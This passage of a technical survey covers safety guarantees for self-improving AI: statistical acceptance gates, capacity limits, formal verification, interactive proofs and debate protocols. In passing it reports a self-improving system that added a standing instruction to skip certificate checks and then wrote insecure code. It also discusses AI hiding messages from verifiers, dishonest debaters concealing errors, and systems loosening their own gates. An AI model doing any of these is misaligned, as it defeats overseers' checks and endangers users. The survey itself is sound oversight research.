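Another limitation is that the margin lets losses add up. Five accepted updates could each lower the true score by nine points, for a total of 45, without any of them counting as harmful. A smaller margin would catch such losses but make each test harder to pass.

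### TRUST's experiments

Gao and colleagues tested five gates on APPS and two reading benchmarks: HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, and DROP, whose questions require operations such as counting or arithmetic. The system could change its reasoning rules, its choice of context, its memory and its workflow, but not the underlying language model. For each benchmark, they used two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash, and ran each gate five times for 30 rounds. They measured the results on 300 tasks that the loop did not use.

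The table gives averages over the six combinations of benchmark and model. SGM appears twice because the researchers tried it with two statistical bounds. The last column gives the largest fall from an earlier score during a run.

| Gate | Final gain (points) | Accepted updates that were not improvements | Improvements accepted | Largest fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.59% | 50.6% | 5.0 |
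| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8.4% | 0.01 |
| SGM (Hoeffding) | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% | 0 |
| SGM (Bernstein) | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.78% | 14.3% | 0.05 |

The third column counts every accepted update that did not raise the test score, including ties, so it is a stricter measure than the one in TRUST's theorem. The share fell from 45.59% under the greedy gate to 2.78% under TRUST. All of TRUST's errors occurred in two of its 30 runs. PACE made fewer errors, but it accepted fewer improvements and ended with a lower score in all six combinations.

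The greedy gate's final gain was only about one point below TRUST's, and it beat TRUST in two of the six combinations, so many of its bad updates must have done little lasting damage. TRUST's clearer advantage is that its performance almost never declined, whereas the greedy gate's fell by 8.5 points on average in its worst combination.

The experiments also favoured gates that accept a few large improvements. The researchers had built known weaknesses into the starting system, so some early proposals could raise the score greatly. This may explain how TRUST achieved the highest gain while accepting only one improvement in seven. If all available improvements had been small, 40 tasks per test would probably have been too few for any of the statistical gates.

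SGM's poor result has a similar explanation. With 40 tasks in each round, Hoeffding's formula requires an advantage of 32 points in the first round and 52 points in the thirtieth, even with SGM's generous total error budget of 50%. SGM might do much better with several hundred tasks per test.

The correction for reused tasks has a clearer effect. On HotpotQA with DeepSeek, 23% of TRUST's accepted updates failed to improve the test score when β was zero, compared with 10% at β = 0.01 and none at β = 0.03. The benefit of letting a language model direct the spending is less certain, because it raised the final score from 43.8% to 44.9%, a difference of about one standard error.

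Chen and colleagues mention another gate, REUSE, which controls the error from reusing the same data. In its developers' experiments, REUSE reduced false acceptances to zero, from as much as 20.7% under existing methods.

None of these gates can detect harm that the tests don't measure. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment with Hyperagents in which some benchmark tasks used websites with self-signed security certificates. The system added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

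### Keeping capacity bounded

TRUST's allowance for reused data is an estimate that may be wrong. Wang and colleagues avoid needing such an allowance by limiting what the system can become. They study systems that learn from examples and can change the class of rules they choose from. Such a system can have a PAC guarantee that holds for every distribution of examples if and only if the union of all the classes it could reach under its own procedure for accepting changes has a finite VC dimension.

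If the dimension is finite, the usual bounds on the number of examples apply to the combined class. If it is infinite, then for any number of examples m, the class can label some set of at least 2m outcomes in every possible way. Suppose these outcomes are equally likely and coin tosses determine their true labels. A learner that sees m examples gets no information about the labels of the outcomes it hasn't seen, so it is wrong on about half of those.

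Wang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a system that classifies numbers between −1 and 1 by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree d can change sign at most d times, so the VC dimension is d + 1. The system raises the degree by one whenever this increases its own measure of success. Earlier polynomials remain available, so the best fit to the examples never gets worse. If 20 different numbers are labelled by coin tosses, a polynomial of degree 19 can fit every label, but it will predict only half of new labels correctly. More examples would reveal the problem, but the system could respond by raising the degree again.

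If the designer limits the degree to 10, the VC dimension never exceeds 11. About 91,000 examples are then enough for an error of 1% by the bound of Blumer and colleagues, provided that some polynomial within the limit is exactly right. The system can change how it fits the polynomial without affecting this bound, because the class stays the same.

A real computer's memory is always finite, so whether capacity is finite or infinite matters less than how large the capacity limit is compared with the available data. There are fewer than 2^(L+1) programs of up to L bits, so their VC dimension is at most L. If L is ten trillion, the bound requires far more examples than anyone could label. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that large neural networks often do much better than worst-case bounds suggest. A system that exceeds the limit may still learn well, but this theorem no longer guarantees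 it.

### Two conditions for accepting a change

To keep the guarantee, Wang and colleagues propose a gate with two conditions. The designer first chooses a family of rules with limited capacity, before seeing the validation data. Let ε_V be a number such that, with high probability, the measured error of every rule in this family is within ε_V of its true error. The gate accepts a change only if:

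- the measured error on the validation data falls by at least 2ε_V + τ, where τ is a margin chosen by the designer
- the new class of rules lies entirely within the chosen family.

Even if the old rule's measured error is too high by as much as ε_V and the new rule's is too low by as much as ε_V, the true error still falls by at least τ. This also limits the number of accepted changes. A system that starts with an error of 30% can make at most 30 if each must reduce the error by at least one percentage point.

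The gate can reuse the validation data for any number of proposals, because ε_V covers all the rules in the family at once. The price is a larger validation set. For a family of F rules and a failure probability of δ, Hoeffding's bound gives

ε_V = √(ln(2F/δ) / (2n))

with n validation tasks. If the family contains every version that a 1,000-bit patch can produce, F is up to 2^1000, and reducing ε_V to 1% takes about 3.5 million tasks for δ = 5%.

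Giving the proposer less feedback can make the family much smaller. Suppose the proposer receives only the gate's accept-or-reject decision on each change, and its random choices are independent of the validation data. Thirty rounds can then lead to fewer than 2^30 different proposals, and about 4,900 tasks are enough for an ε_V of 5%. But the proposer gets at most one bit of feedback per round, so it may need many more rounds to find an improvement.

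A capacity limit has to apply to all reachable versions combined, not just to each version separately. Suppose each version can use only one rule, a particular lookup table. A class with a single rule has a VC dimension of zero, but the tables of all the versions together can match any set of labels. A system that switches to whichever version fits the validation data could then reach a measured error of zero while its true error stayed at 50%. Likewise, if the system can change its tools, memory and model at the same time, separate limits on each part may not limit what they can do together.

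The guarantee also fails if the system can loosen the conditions. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gate unchangeable, enforcing it from outside the system, or requiring every change to the gate to preserve the capacity limit. The last option needs a way to check that each change does this, and they don't claim to have solved that problem.

### The evidence behind published claims

Chen and colleagues examined the evidence researchers offer for recursive self-improvement. They collected 173 preprints, most of them from 2026, whose titles or abstracts used that phrase or a close variant. Of these, 114 presented and tested a working system, and 90 described their own system as recursively self-improving.

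Of these 90 studies, 90% reported some evaluation beyond the tasks that guided development, including studies that separated the two sets of tasks only partly or did not explain how. 60% used tasks that had played no part in choosing changes, checkpoints or settings, and 22% ran the whole loop at least twice and evaluated the results outside the development process. Without repeated runs, readers cannot tell whether a loop usually works or succeeded once by chance.

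Evidence that the improvement procedure itself had become better was even rarer. Of the 26 studies that claimed such an improvement, 23 reported a related comparison, but only four applied an earlier and a later procedure to the same starting system with the same budget.

This comparison is necessary because the system and its improvement procedure usually change together. Suppose the earlier and later procedures would each raise system A's score by 10 points and system B's by 80. If researchers observe only the earlier procedure on A and the later one on B, the later one appears far better, although the two are equally good. A higher final score or faster progress in later rounds could likewise come from a change in either the system or the procedure.

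Results on separate test tasks can also be misleading if the same kind of judge grades both development and testing. For example, if a language model scores long answers higher, a loop that uses it as a judge will tend to produce longer answers. A similar model grading the final test may then score the new answers higher even when human experts would see no improvement.

The audit's figures are somewhat uncertain because a language model did most of the first coding. A human independently coded a random sample of 30 studies, and a third reader, who didn't know which answers came from the human, settled the 177 disagreements and sided with the human in 174. In this sample, only 45% of the studies of recursively self-improving systems used tasks that had played no part in selection, and 14% evaluated repeated runs. The evidence may therefore be scarcer than the main figures suggest. But the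 audit recorded only what the papers reported, so a missing test does not show that a system would have failed it.

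## Specifications, certificates and interactive proofs

Statistical tests measure how a system performs on the kinds of tasks they sample. A designer who needs a stronger guarantee can prove one narrow property, such as that a robot arm never leaves its cage, rather than judge the whole system. The designer can also require a certificate with every answer, so that a simple checker can confirm the answer even if the system that produced it is untrusted.

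### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of designs with three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

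The AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, because its outputs take effect only after the verifier approves them. The verifier only has to rule out the harms in the specification, whereas a Gödel machine must prove that a rewrite is useful.

One of the paper's examples is a machine that synthesises DNA to order. The specification requires it to refuse sequences that could help produce pathogens or toxins. The world model relates molecular structures to disease, and the system has to show that the risk from each sequence is below a fixed limit.

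Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each part by how much safety they would provide. On their 0-to-10 scale for verifiers, a standard set of tests scores 2, a proven upper limit on the probability of failure scores 9, and a proof short enough for people to read scores 10. They consider a guarantee strong at level 8 and above. At level 8, the tester at least knows how much of the system's possible behaviour remains unexamined.

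### What the world model leaves out

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs would not cause the Perseverance Mars lander's software to fail. The proof didn't cover the landing itself or a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so flawless software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

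He considers the DNA example far out of reach. Predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating a body of some 36 trillion cells for years, but a leading simulation in 2022 covered only 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A reader replied in a comment on his essay that a designer can ask a narrower question, such as whether the machine can make certain listed pathogens. That question is much easier, but the answer doesn't cover pathogens missing from the list.

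Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model has to be correct but not exact. It can be a sound overapproximation, which allows for everything that can really happen and perhaps for some things that can't. If the model shows only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, and the specification permits 60, the proof works without the exact temperature. But a model broad enough to include every real possibility may also include disasters that can't happen, and then it can't be used to prove the system safe. One commenter calls the claim that useful overapproximations are feasible "risible", and another asks how anyone would construct one for human psychology. Their doubts are much more serious for systems that talk to people than for a machine in a closed room.

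Learning the world model from data doesn't remove the problem. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns that accurate predictions don't make a world model safe, because errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning and later updates. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learning a simplified symbolic model alongside the predictive one, so that a verifier can analyse the symbolic model and measure how far it differs from the predictive one.

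A designer can also state how reliable the model is. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues note, a plan that is provably safe in the model for n steps is really safe with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

Suppose ε is one in a million and the system takes ten steps a second. The guarantee is then 96% for an hour but only 42% for a day. The paper therefore suggests approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode.

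Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. Explicit assumptions are useful because other people can examine them, but they can still be false. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, because the proofs depended on the hardware behaving as designed.

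### What the specification leaves out

A proof that a chatbot never gives harmful advice requires a formal definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that such a definition is hard to write, and that a measurable substitute may stop tracking harm once a capable system optimises for it. If human values have no short description, a specification covering all of them would be as hard to write as the goal itself.

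Ammann answers that a specification only has to define the states a system must avoid in one setting. For a robot arm, that might be any position outside its cage. The designer can then leave most human values out of the specification, but the guarantee covers only those states in that setting, so it would not rule out the arm crushing a parcel inside the cage.

Language models can translate ordinary instructions into formal rules. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that these translations usually follow the grammar of the formal language but often fail to express what the person meant. A proof based on a wrong translation gives false assurance. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) adds that even a program verified against a correct specification can act unsafely if its sensors report the wrong state or an action has an unexpected effect.

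An AI could also hide a message in its choice among several correct solutions. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The AI can then only give that solution or decline to answer, so it controls at most one bit per task. For the many tasks without a unique solution, she proposes limiting the number of bits the AI can convey through its choice.

### Checking a neural network

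Verifying a property of a neural network means searching for a counterexample. Many common networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which computes a weighted sum z and outputs max(0, z). Suppose a tiny network has one input x between 0 and 1 and the output

y = max(0, 2x − 1) + max(0, 1 − 3x),

and the designer wants y never to exceed 1. Each unit is either on or off, so there are four cases, and within each case all the constraints are linear:

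- Both units are on only if x is at least 1/2 and at most 1/3, which is impossible.
- If only the first is on, y = 2x − 1, which is at most 1.
- If only the second is on, y = 1 − 3x, which is also at most 1.
- If both are off, y = 0.

No case contains a counterexample, so the property holds for every x. With 300 units, however, there can be 2^300 cases.

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the exact problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but finding one can be as hard as solving any puzzle with quickly checkable solutions. One can see this by building a logical formula into a network. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. For a clause such as "A or B or C", the network computes

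1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c),

which is 1 if at least one of the three inputs is 1, and 0 if all are 0. "Not C" enters as 1 − c. For each variable, the network also computes max(0, 1 − 2a) + max(0, 2a − 1), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when a is exactly 0 or 1. With k clauses and n variables, the sum of all these terms can reach k + n only if some setting of the variables makes every clause true. A verifier that could always tell whether the output stays below k + n would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind, and nobody knows a method that does so in a reasonable time.

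Practical verifiers avoid most of the cases by computing bounds. In the example, each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2, which is too loose to prove the property. Splitting the input range at x = 1/2 gives a tight enough bound, because one unit is off in each half and y is therefore at most 1. A verifier keeps splitting until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

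Katz and colleagues checked networks of 300 units from an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Later benchmarks include VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, but verifiers can handle such a network only for very small changes to an image. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that eight teams ran their tools on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks, using hardware of equal cost.

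A typical proof in this field shows that an image keeps its label if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. It doesn't show that the label was right, because nobody has a formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying how the whole vehicle should behave instead. "The car does not hit anyone" can be formalised even if "the camera software recognises every pedestrian" cannot.

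### Verified code written by AI

Ordinary programs are easier to verify than neural networks, but verifying them has still taken a great deal of labor. The seL4 operating-system kernel has under 10,000 lines of code, and its original proof took about 20 person-years. Verified components of this kind withstood expert attackers' attempts to break into real systems that used them, including a crewed helicopter.

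*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) names this expert effort as the reason verified software remains rare, and studies how language models can search for the proofs. A small trusted program checks every proof, so a model's mistakes at this stage do no harm. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave existing models formal specifications and had them write both a program and a proof that it was correct. The models succeeded on 82% of problems in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny finds many proof steps automatically, and the three sets contained different problems, so the figures don't rank the languages. Newer models probably succeed more often.

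Such a proof covers all inputs, not just the test cases, but an incomplete specification can still let an empty list pass as sorted.

Some learned algorithms can also be turned into verified programs. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a toy case in which an automatic method examined a network trained to add numbers and wrote Python code for the algorithm the network had learned. This led to a proof in Dafny that the code adds any numbers correctly. It is unclear how far this extends to networks whose behaviour has no compact algorithm.

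The largest programme on guaranteed safe AI has moved towards this kind of work. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 and originally planned to train specialised AI systems to use the programme's verification tools. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), it cancelled that part because general models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis as of May 2026, reports that £18 million moved to the tools and that the first applications will be in cybersecurity. A leading candidate is a formally verified firewall for connections between power stations, water systems and similar infrastructure.

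The thesis also concedes that international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified gatekeepers has become less likely. It predicts that people will spend more of their effort examining specifications, since AI will do more of the proving. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but denies that it can replace work on the safety of general AI systems. The programme's progress so far doesn't refute him, because verifying a firewall doesn't reveal the intentions of the system behind it.

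### The sum-check protocol

If some setting of 40 switches opens a lock, that setting is a certificate for the claim that the lock can be opened. For the claim that no setting opens it, nobody knows a short certificate that works in general. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares an ordinary certificate to a proof in a book, which the reader can't question. In an interactive proof, the verifier can check many claims that have no known short certificate by asking the prover random questions.

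The sum-check protocol is the standard example. Let

f(x, y) = x + 2xy,

and suppose the prover claims that the values of f add up to 4 when x and y each take the values 0 and 1. All arithmetic is modulo 101, so numbers wrap round after 100. The four values are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the claim is true. The verifier could easily add them up, but it can also proceed as follows:

1. The prover adds up f over both values of y but leaves x open, and sends the result, g(x) = 4x. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 0 + 4 = 4.
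2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100 for x, say 7. The sum of f(7, y) over both values of y should now be g(7) = 28.
3. The prover sends f with x = 7 and y left open, h(y) = 7 + 14y. The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 7 + 21 = 28.
4. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 10, and computes f(7, 10) itself. The result is 147, or 46 modulo 101, which agrees with h(10).

Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 5. It can't send 4x, because that would fail the first check, so it has to send another linear function, such as 5x. Two different linear functions agree for at most one value of x. Unless the verifier happens to pick that value, which has a probability of 1/101, the prover must defend a second false sum. With x = 7, it has to claim 35 instead of 28. It then has to send a false h, which again agrees with the true one for at most one value of y. The false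 claim therefore passes with probability at most

1/101 + 1/101 = 2/101,

or about 2%. This limit holds for any prover, however much computing power it has, provided that the verifier's choices are unpredictable.

The saving is large when there are many variables. With 40 variables, the sum has about a trillion terms, but the verifier needs only 40 rounds and one evaluation of f. If f is linear in each variable and the prime is 2^61 − 1 instead of 101, a false claim passes with probability below 2 in 10^17. To apply this to a logical formula, one replaces "A and B" by the product ab and "not A" by 1 − a. The resulting polynomial is 1 for every setting that makes the formula true and 0 for the others, so a sum of zero proves that no setting makes it true. The polynomial's degree in each variable may be higher than 1, which raises the error probability in proportion. The prover may still have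 to go through all trillion settings.

Adi Shamir proved that every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it takes exponential time, has an interactive proof (*State of the Art Report*, 2023). With two provers who can't communicate, the verifier can check a computation of T steps in time that grows only as a power of log T, apart from the time it needs to read the input (*On the works of Avi Wigderson*, 2023). *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) uses the proof assistant Isabelle to check proofs of the protocol's security properties.

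### Models that prove their answers

A PAC guarantee bounds how often a model is wrong, but a user can't tell from it whether a particular answer is wrong. Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues addressed this in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* by training a model to prove each answer's correctness to a fixed verifier. The verifier is sound for every input and prover, so it almost never accepts a wrong answer. Training affects only how often the model successfully proves a correct one.

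Their experiment used the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 252 and 105, the answer is 21. The model also has to supply whole numbers that combine the two inputs to give the answer, here

5 × 105 − 2 × 252 = 21.

The verifier checks this equation and confirms that 21 divides both inputs. Any common divisor of the inputs also divides the left side, so it cannot be larger than 21. A small language model trained on accepted proofs could prove about 60% of its answers. Adding intermediate steps of the calculation to the training examples raised this to about 96%.

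The method needs an exact verifier for the task, as universal search does. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies cases where a person questions a model about its answer. People make mistakes when they check, so the guarantee for an algorithm that performs every check exactly doesn't apply to them.

### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed using a second AI to help a human judge. One AI defends an answer, the other attacks it, and they narrow the dispute to a point that the judge can settle. For example, a dispute about a large code change might narrow to which version of a library a company uses.

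In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits the judge has to read. Suppose Alice and Bob debate the output of a circuit with about a million logic gates. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob either accepts this or points to a gate she got wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes 20 bits, and then the gate's output and its two inputs, which take three more. In general, a circuit of s gates needs at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. The paper also proves that for every problem debate can decide efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. But the debaters have unlimited computing power in this model, so these bounds limit only the judge's work.

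When debaters have limited computing power, a dishonest one can hide an error where nobody can find it. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime and divides this into 100 subclaims, each stating that one range contains no factor. Bob learns from a fast test that the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal a factor, so he can't say which subclaim is false. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. A 2024 protocol avoids it by making the debaters write out the full argument, which may be extremely long, in steps that people can judge.

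*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task so that he only gives each subclaim a probability, and Alice has to choose one she thinks is too high or too low. In the example, he could give each range a 99% chance of containing no factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't show that any of these estimates is wrong, and Bob wins. The paper proves that an honest Bob can win on average with computation comparable to Alice's.

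However, Alice can also lose with some correct arguments. If the number really were prime, Bob's estimates would be off by only one percentage point each, which may be too little for Alice to exploit. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only with a stable argument, whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in these probabilities. The paper's July 2026 revision corrects an error in the definition of stability that had invalidated the main theorem of an earlier version. Failing on unstable arguments makes the protocol less useful, but it doesn't let a dishonest Alice win.

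*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) obtains a stronger guarantee for the same class of problems. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice asserts that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 subclaims are false. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has about a one in four chance of finding a false one. If Alice asserts that only 50 papers support the claim, a single false subclaim could change the result, and Bob's chance of finding it would be one in 50. The rules therefore let Bob object that her argument is too sensitive, in which case she loses.

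Let ρ measure this sensitivity, so that Bob's chance of picking a false subclaim is at least 1/ρ. After d levels of debate, he reaches a false subclaim at the bottom with probability at least ρ^(−d). With ρ = 4 and five levels, this bound is 1 in 1,024, so about 7,100 repetitions give a 99.9% chance of catching a lie, compared with 99^5, or about 9.5 billion, end points in the full tree of subclaims. Honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. The 2025 protocol, by contrast, gives its guarantee only on average and requires Bob to adapt to Alice.

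Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do better than about ρ^d if it treats the judge as a black box and assumes nothing about how human judgements relate to one another. Both protocols assume the judge is right about the final subclaims. If people consistently misjudge one kind of subclaim, a dishonest debater can steer every debate towards it.

### A time limit with a verified fallback

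Most of these methods don't limit how long the main system takes, and some systems may never finish. A designer can still guarantee a response in time by adding a simple fallback whose running time is known.

Suppose a car needs a new command every 100 milliseconds. A timer gives the main controller 60 milliseconds to propose one, and a checker then has 20 milliseconds to examine it. If no approved command exists after 80 milliseconds, a fallback issues a braking command within the next 10. The car therefore has a command within 90 milliseconds, even if the main controller runs forever. This guarantee requires proven time limits for the checker, the fallback and the switch between them. The main controller must also be unable to stop the timer or use up the processor time the other parts need.

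A command in time is useful only if the fallback is still safe at that point. In the design that Ammann describes, known as black-box simplex, the checker therefore approves a command only if the fallback could still take over safely afterwards. At 20 metres per second, a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs

20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres

to stop. Driving on for another tenth of a second takes 2 metres, so the checker approves it only if a stationary obstacle will be at least 42 metres away when the command starts. If the main controller then fails to propose anything, 40 metres remain and the car can stop. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the car stays safe indefinitely although the checker looks only a moment ahead. The checker doesn't need to understand how the main controller works.

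The proof again depends on the world model. On a wet road where the car brakes at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs 67 metres to stop, and the fallback would fail. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring whether observations match the model and switching to the fallback when they don't, but the monitor has to detect the wet road while the car still has room to stop.

A fallback also guarantees only that the system responds, even if the response doesn't complete the task. For example, if a car's main controller never meets the deadline, the car never leaves its parking space. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which blocking most of the unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks. A system that answers questions may fall back to "don't know". A self-improving system can keep its current version whenever the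 gate reaches its time limit, but this is safe only if the current version is safe.
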